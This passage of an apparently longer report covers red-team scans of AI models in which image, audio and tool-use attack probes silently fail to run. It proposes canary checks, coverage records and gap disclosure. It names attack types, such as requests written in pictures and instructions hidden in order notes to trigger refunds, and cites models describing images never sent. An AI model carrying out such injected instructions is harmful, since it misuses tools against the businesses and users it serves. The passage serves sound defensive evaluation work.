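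One criterion would reveal some missing items because it requires a report to state how many questions the model answered. If those questions were part of a longer test, then for full credit the report must also give the full test's length and explain how the developer chose the subset. Suppose a biology test has 100 questions, and the harness drops 40 because it can't send their diagrams. For full credit, the developer would have to report that the model answered only the 60 of 100 questions without diagrams.

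The summary of STREAM's criteria has no item for failed runs or for the types of input tested. Most criteria apply separately to each evaluation in the report, so if all 100 questions in a test failed to run and the developer left the test out, readers would have no entry to score against those criteria. McCaslin and colleagues list selective testing and disclosure among the problems with current reports. They caution that STREAM's first version isn't sufficient for red teaming, which includes most of the attacks in garak and similar tools.

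STREAM also counts only information in the report itself, so a developer can't get credit by pointing to an older card. This rule would help readers of system cards.

McCaslin and colleagues describe two other recent proposals: "Audit Cards", which record an evaluation's resource limits and independent review, and a checklist for agent benchmarks that includes reporting known limitations. A missing audio package could reasonably be listed in either, but the developer would first have to notice it.

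### What financial auditors do

Financial auditors have dealt with missing evidence for much longer. Suppose a company hires an auditor after the year ends, too late to watch staff count the goods in its warehouse. The auditor first looks for another way to check the stock, such as a later count and the sales records. If that doesn't work, the auditor must decide whether an error in the stock figure could be material, meaning large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts.

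If an auditor cannot check a company's stock, and undetected errors could be material but would affect only part of the accounts, international auditing standards require a qualified opinion. The auditor approves the accounts "except for" the possible effects of the unchecked stock, and explains the problem. If undetected errors could affect the accounts much more widely, the auditor must issue a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion. An auditor who has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are seriously wrong gives an adverse opinion instead. Readers can therefore tell a failed check from one that the auditor could not carry out.

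The idea of materiality also suits red-team reports, where a tester could call a gap material if the missing results could change the decision to release the model. In the earlier invented example, the full rate could be as high as 21.6%, so the gap is material if the release limit is 5%. If only 2% of the attacks were missing, the full rate could not exceed 3.96%, and the decision would stand. But those few attacks might be the only ones that used speech, so the tester should also judge materiality for each type of input.

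The comparison with financial auditing is weaker in two respects. Accounting rules specify which statements a company must produce, so an auditor can see when one is missing, but there is no agreed list of probes that developers must run on a model. The auditor is also independent of the company, whereas developers write their own system cards.

Illinois's audits solve only the problem of independence. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but doesn't specify which. If these include the rule on missing evidence, an auditor who couldn't see the test logs would have to say so. The rule wouldn't apply to an auditor who saw the logs and found that the developer had never tested speech, because no evidence would be missing. The audit's result would then depend on what the developer had promised in its framework.

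### What clinical trials do

McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, as a precedent for their standard. CONSORT asks researchers to account for participants at each stage, usually in a diagram, and to give reasons for losses and exclusions. People may leave a trial because a drug makes them ill, so counting only those who stayed could make the drug look safer than it is.

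A scan can lose its hardest tests in a similar way. The table applies the same approach to an invented scan.

| Stage of a trial | Equivalent in a scan | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| People considered but not enrolled, with reasons | Available attacks the tester left out | 400 of 1,400, because they duplicate others |
| People assigned to a treatment | Planned attacks | 1,000 |
| People who never received the treatment, with reasons | Attacks not sent | 200: 150 image (text-only connection) and 50 audio (missing package) |
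| People lost during the trial, with reasons | Attacks with no usable reply | 12 (server timed out) |
| People included in the analysis | Scored attacks | 788 |

A reader of this table would know that the score rests on 788 text attacks, and why. Testers can also fill the gap more easily than medical researchers, who may never get back a patient who has left a study. A tester can install the audio package and send the 50 recordings the next day.

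The first row is the weakest because researchers can count the people they considered for a trial, but the number of available attacks depends on whose catalogue the tester uses. A developer could start with a catalogue that has no audio attacks and truthfully report that nothing was missing. Starting with the inputs the product accepts would make this harder, since few products accept more than text, images, audio, video and files, and any user can check the list. State laws already require developers to list outputs, and lawmakers could partly achieve this by requiring them to list inputs too.

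### The case against publishing gaps

A public list of untested inputs could point attackers towards weaknesses. A general entry such as "audio not tested" would help them little, because spoken attacks are easy to try. A detailed entry is more dangerous. If a developer disclosed that it had never tested whether a recording could make its agent misuse a particular payment tool, a criminal might save weeks of searching.

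Timing matters too. A developer can fix a hosted model after finding a gap, but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

A duty to list gaps could also lead developers to run hundreds of easy tests so that they have fewer gaps to report. One recording of a read-aloud prompt would be enough to mark audio as "tested". McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid this superficial compliance by asking specific questions, such as how the developer chose a subset of items. A list of gaps would need similar questions, including how many attacks the developer ran and whether any disguised the request.

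Developers may also fear that regulators or courts will treat an admitted gap as proof of negligence, which would give them a reason not to look for gaps. The EU Code addresses the same fear about serious incidents by stating that reporting one "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A rule on missing tests could include the same assurance.

### Telling only regulators or auditors

Developers could disclose the details in confidence to avoid helping attackers. The EU's AI Office already receives unredacted model reports, except where national security laws require redactions. California has a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and it exempts these summaries from public records requests. Under STREAM, a developer can give sensitive details to an independent body, which then confirms in the published report that it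 has received them. These arrangements would need little change to include a list of missing tests.

Confidential disclosure offers less protection when the regulator's access is limited. In Illinois, the auditor can see unredacted material, but the state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report. They might therefore never learn about a testing gap if the developer redacted any mention of it as a trade secret or a security risk.

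It also doesn't help buyers. A company choosing a model for a voice assistant needs to know whether the developer tested speech, and it can't ask the AI Office. The developer could publish one line for each type of input, stating whether it tested that input and, if not, why. It could give the names of the missing attacks only to the regulator or auditor. An attacker would learn little from "speech: not tested, software fault", but a buyer would know to run its own speech tests before launch.

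## How can an evaluator catch and record probes that did not run?

A developer can write "speech: not tested, software fault" only if somebody has noticed the fault. Harnesses don't reliably report such faults, so an evaluator needs a separate check. Before the scan, the evaluator lists what should run. The evaluator also sends a few harmless messages to test whether pictures, sound and tool calls get through, and counts what the detectors scored after the scan.

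### Listing what the product accepts and does

The evaluator starts by listing every input that users can send to the finished product, every kind of output the product returns and every tool it can use. The product's own screens are a safer source for this list than the harness's settings, which describe only the connection. The customer-service assistant accepts typing, speech and photographs, and it can look up orders and pay refunds. If it also answers callers aloud, the list includes speech as an output. Notes that customers attach to an order belong on the list too, because the assistant reads them and an attacker could write one.

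Next to each entry, the evaluator lists the probes that must run and the number of attempts. Full probe names are best, since a family name such as garak's `probes.audio` may select no probes. If an entry has no probe in the tool's catalogue, the team can cover it with another tool or a few hand-made attacks.

An evaluator can catch probes that the developers switched off by comparing this list with what the harness is about to run. A short script could print garak's lists of unknown names and inactive families before the scan.

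The evaluator must not copy the list from the harness's own selection. If a harness drops a probe and treats the rest as the plan, the planned and completed tests will always match. *On disabling tests*, written for developers of the Chromium browser, describes the same problem with tests that a programmer leaves out when compiling the software for a particular system. The only way to find out that such a test exists is to read the source code.

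### Fixing the environment

The easiest way to prevent missing packages is to use a pinned environment, a stored setup that fixes the exact version of every package. It should include the optional packages for pictures, sound and video, as well as the probes' image files. Everyone who runs the scan then uses the same setup.

The evaluator should load every required probe once before sending anything. Evron similarly recommends that makers of code scanners check that every rule they ship runs in at least one default configuration. Loading takes minutes and exposes a missing package before the overnight scan begins.

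Updates can undo this work. Dreadnode's *End-to-end multimodal AI red teaming* (2026), the notes for a July release, explains that the company made the video package MoviePy optional because a conflict with another package had stopped people from installing the software. The change was sensible, but a team that rebuilt its machine with only the standard installation would no longer have MoviePy. Evron also advises users to clear stored results after an update, because some scanners reuse verdicts from an earlier version.

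### Sending a harmless test item

A probe can load correctly and still lose its image before it reaches the model. In June 2026, a developer named Yanis was using a Gemini model through a gateway, software that passes requests on to model providers, from the company Archestra. Text got through, but images and files did not. Archestra's staff confirmed that the gateway dropped them when it converted requests for Gemini, Anthropic and Cohere, and they had a fix ready that evening. Until then, an image scan sent through the gateway could have run as a text-only scan without anyone noticing.

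One harmless message would have exposed the fault. The evaluator puts a randomly chosen word in a picture and asks the model what the word is, keeping the word out of the typed question and the file name. If the model gives the right word, it received the content of the picture.

The answer to a vaguer question, such as "What does this picture show?", proves little, because models often describe pictures that nobody sent. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 subject areas. The leading models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions that are common in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Some invented details were as specific as a car's number plate.

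The evaluator can check that the model received the picture by putting a random word in it and asking the model to name the word. If the evaluator draws the word from a list of 2,000, a model that never received the picture has one chance in 2,000 of naming it, however it guesses. Each scan needs a new word so that a stored reply can't supply the answer. The evaluator can also repeat the question without the picture, a comparison that *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses to identify answers that don't depend on the image. A correct answer without the picture would mean that the word had leaked.

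According to *HalluAudio* (2026), many audio models produce fluent, specific transcripts of clips that contain no intelligible speech. So an audio probe should contain a random spoken word, preferably one that doesn't sound like another word.

The word might also reach the model without the sound, because some products turn speech into text and pass on only the transcript. The transcript would omit the background noise and overlapping voices used in the stronger audio attacks. An evaluator could detect this with a few clips of everyday sounds, such as a bell, a dog and a train, in random order. For products that extract the writing from photographs, the evaluator could use a row of coloured shapes.

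To test tools, the evaluator can plant a random word in the notes of a dummy order and ask the assistant to look the order up. A correct answer shows that the call went out, the tool returned something and the model read it. Tool calls can work on one hosting setup and fail on another. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a program for hosting models. The first results were "broken", although Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 tool calls from 4,000 requests, all in the correct format. EvalScope, an evaluation tool, offers a fuller check for this model family by replaying 2,000 prompts on another company's service and comparing the tool calls with Moonshot's.

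The evaluator also needs to test each detector, which can be done without running the target. The evaluator plays the detector one spoken reply that it should flag and one that it should pass. A detector that reads only text will misjudge at least one of them or return no verdict.

All these test items must travel by the same connection, in the same message template and file format, as the real attacks. Even then, the route can change overnight. API7's *Audio Input and Output with Chat Completions* warns that its gateway can lose the audio if it falls back to a provider that accepts only text. Repeating the test items with new words after each group of probes would catch that. Merge's gateway instead returns an error before contacting the provider if the route can't carry the type of input.

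The evaluator should label the test items so that they don't count toward the score, as Microsoft does with the messages PyRIT sends to check a target's capabilities. The evaluator should also check a wrong answer before attributing it to the connection, since the model may have misread the picture. Large, clear print makes misreading less likely.

### Comparing planned and scored attempts

After the scan, the evaluator counts how many attempts in each group the harness planned, how many it sent, how many got a reply and how many were scored. The stage where the count drops narrows down the cause. If the harness sent nothing, the fault lies in selection, loading or the modality check. If it sent 50 recordings and got no replies, the connection probably failed. If it got 50 replies but no scores, the fault is probably in the detector.

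The scan should fail if any required group has no scored attempts, and the error message should name the group. Software teams have long used such rules. The Test Anything Protocol's *TAP specification* defines a text format for test results in which a skipped test can carry a reason. In its example of a file skipped entirely, the reason is that a package called WWW::Mechanize is "not installed". A program can also declare in advance how many tests it will run, and *Write tests that implement the Test Anything Protocol*, a programmer's manual, explains that the harness can then detect missing tests.

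Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically, has a plugin that can fail a build when too many tests are skipped. A safety scan needs a separate limit for each required group of probes, because a small group such as audio could be skipped entirely without exceeding a limit for the whole scan. For groups that ran only in part, the team can use the earlier bounds on the true rate to work out how many missing probes it can tolerate.

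A bug report for the same Jenkins plugin describes builds that failed when the plugin found no test files, even though users had set it to ignore missing files. The developers fixed this, but the old behaviour would be right for a required group of safety probes.

A pass rate also depends on whether the total includes tests that didn't run. The Python projects in *DyPyBench* (2024), a collection for software researchers, have 29,511 tests, of which 27,569 pass, 270 fail and 1,672 are skipped. The published pass rate of 93% includes the skipped tests in the total. Without them it would be 99%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who has only one of them can't work out how many tests were skipped.

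### Faults that still escape

A probe can run, receive a score and test nothing. Programmers call the equivalent a "rotten green" test, one that passes although its checks never execute. *RTj* (2019), which presents a tool for finding these tests in Java programs, reports 427 in 26 projects. In one example, the check sits inside a loop over a list, so it never runs if the list is empty. A picture probe sent without its picture would be similar. The counts would look right, and so would the test item, because it shows only that the connection can carry a picture. The simplest way to find this fault is to open a few of the messages the harness sent.

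Some probes work as designed but are too weak or too old. To tell these from broken probes, the evaluator can first run the probe against an older model that it is known to defeat, such as LLaVA-1.5 for FigStep. If the attack fails even there, the probe is probably broken. If it succeeds, the probe works, but a current attacker might still do better. No count can show whether that is so, which means someone has to keep reading new research and replacing probes that no longer defeat current models.

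The procedure also depends on the first list being complete. If customers can forward email attachments to the assistant and nobody on the team remembers that they can, every later step will pass without covering those attachments. Both an engineer who built the product and someone who uses it the way customers do should check the list.

### Dreadnode's list of skipped items

Dreadnode's July 2026 release made skipped tests easier to see. Users can run a named collection of tests, which the company calls a task set. Before the release, only the command line showed which tasks an evaluation had skipped and why. The evaluation page now shows this list too, so people who never saw the command line can read it. That should satisfy Evron's two rules for notice, since the list reaches the person who uses the results and identifies what is missing.

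The same release made several faults easier to recognise. If the packages for Nova Sonic, a speech model, are missing, the user now sees a clear error instead of an obscure import failure. If cloud credentials are missing, the connection now stops quickly instead of hanging for more than nine minutes. When a call to the target fails, the results now show the actual error instead of "(no response)", so a reader can tell a wrong key from a refusal.

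According to Dreadnode's *Task Sets*, the platform looks up each task in the list and marks it as resolved, lacking a verifier or not found. A task without a verifier still runs but gets no score. The platform skips any task it can't find and gives the reason, so that a typing error "never silently shrinks your run". It also stores a snapshot of the tasks that ran, which later changes to the set don't alter. The file that accompanies exported logs lists samples that never ran as skipped, according to Dreadnode's *Running evaluations*.

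The feature covers evaluation tasks, but Dreadnode doesn't describe an equivalent for its red-team attacks. The feature also can't report a task that nobody added to the set.

### A specimen coverage record

A coverage record lists every relevant probe or group of probes with its outcome and the reason for that outcome. The example below covers an invented scan of the customer-service assistant.

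| Part of the product | Probe group | Required | Planned | Scored | Outcome and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | Text jailbreaks | Yes | 800 | 796 | Scored; 4 errors (server timed out) |
| Photographs | English requests written in pictures | Yes | 150 | 150 | Scored |
| Photographs | Slovenian requests written in pictures | No | 0 | 0 | Not selected; translations not ready |
| Speech | Plain recordings | Yes | 50 | 50 | Scored |
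| Speech | Recordings with added noise | Yes | 50 | 0 | Error; the test clip sent afterwards did not arrive, so the team discarded the results |
| Spoken replies | Harmful content in the assistant's voice | Yes | 40 | 0 | Unscoreable; the detector reads only text |
| Refund tool | Instructions hidden in order notes | Yes | 60 | 57 | Scored; 3 errors (sandbox stopped) |
| Video | None | No | 0 | 0 | Not applicable; the app does not accept video |

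The full record would also include the date, the connection, the result of each test item, and the versions of the model, harness and packages.

This scan fails, because two required groups have no scores. Both gaps are cheap to close. The team can correct the route and send the 50 noisy recordings again, and one person could listen to 40 half-minute replies in 20 minutes. If the team released the product first, its public report could say:

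"We scored attacks by typed message, English text in photographs, plain speech and the refund tool. We have no results for speech with added noise (the connection failed), spoken replies (our software could not judge them) or Slovenian text in photographs (the translations were not ready)."

### What the checks cost

Running the test items takes very little computing, while running the missing probes can take a lot. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a set of tests that Moonshot publishes for companies that host its models. The preliminary tests, which cover settings, must all pass before the benchmarks begin, and a five-minute reading test then checks that images are handled properly. The complete set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so stopping when an early check fails can save hours of computing. Moonshot also says that it did not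 release a coding test for agents because the test depends on a sandbox.

Licensed datasets cause delays that money may not solve. While a team waits for a dataset owner's approval, it can record the pending approval as the reason the probes did not run. It can also make its own images of written requests, although these won't replace photographs of violence or weapons.

A pinned environment needs regular, deliberate updates, because its packages stop receiving security fixes and its probes become outdated. The team has to repeat the loading check after each update.

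False alarms may be the greatest threat to the procedure, since people soon ignore a check that fails every night without good reason. Harmless skips are common in ordinary software. Job and Hora, in *How and Why Developers Implement OS-Specific Tests*, examined 100 popular Python projects and found that 56% had tests that check the operating system. Of the operations in those tests, 17.66% skipped the test. The most common reason for writing such tests was that an external resource was unavailable (29.58%). A rule that failed a scan for every skip would raise false alarms when video probes were skipped on a product that doesn't support video.

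The declared list of required probes avoids most of these alarms. A skipped probe that is not on the list is only recorded, while a required group with no scores stops the release. The team decides once per product which probes apply, so the harness doesn't have to infer from a text connection whether customers can send photographs.

But a team in a hurry can easily get around the list by deleting the entry that fails. Research on ordinary software suggests that people would do this. Kim, Yang and colleagues, in *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (2021), searched 122,000 changes to 15 open-source Java systems and found 3,111 that disabled a test. They followed 3,017 disabled tests up to the start of 2020. Developers had turned 30% back on and deleted 28%, and 41% were still disabled, most of them for years. Developers who turned a test back on typically did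 so within about 39 days.

Kim and colleagues also studied why developers had disabled a sample of 349 tests. Developers had disabled 40% of them because they were failing, and re-enabled only 31% of those after fixing the bug. Other tests needed secret keys, took too long to run or relied on outside packages that were hard to maintain. These obstacles are also common for image, audio and tool-use probes.

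Java programmers made these decisions deliberately, so the percentages may not apply to safety probes. They still support putting a name, a reason and an expiry date on every exemption. If the exemption for Slovenian pictures expired after 30 days, the next scan would fail until someone supplied the translations or publicly renewed the exemption.
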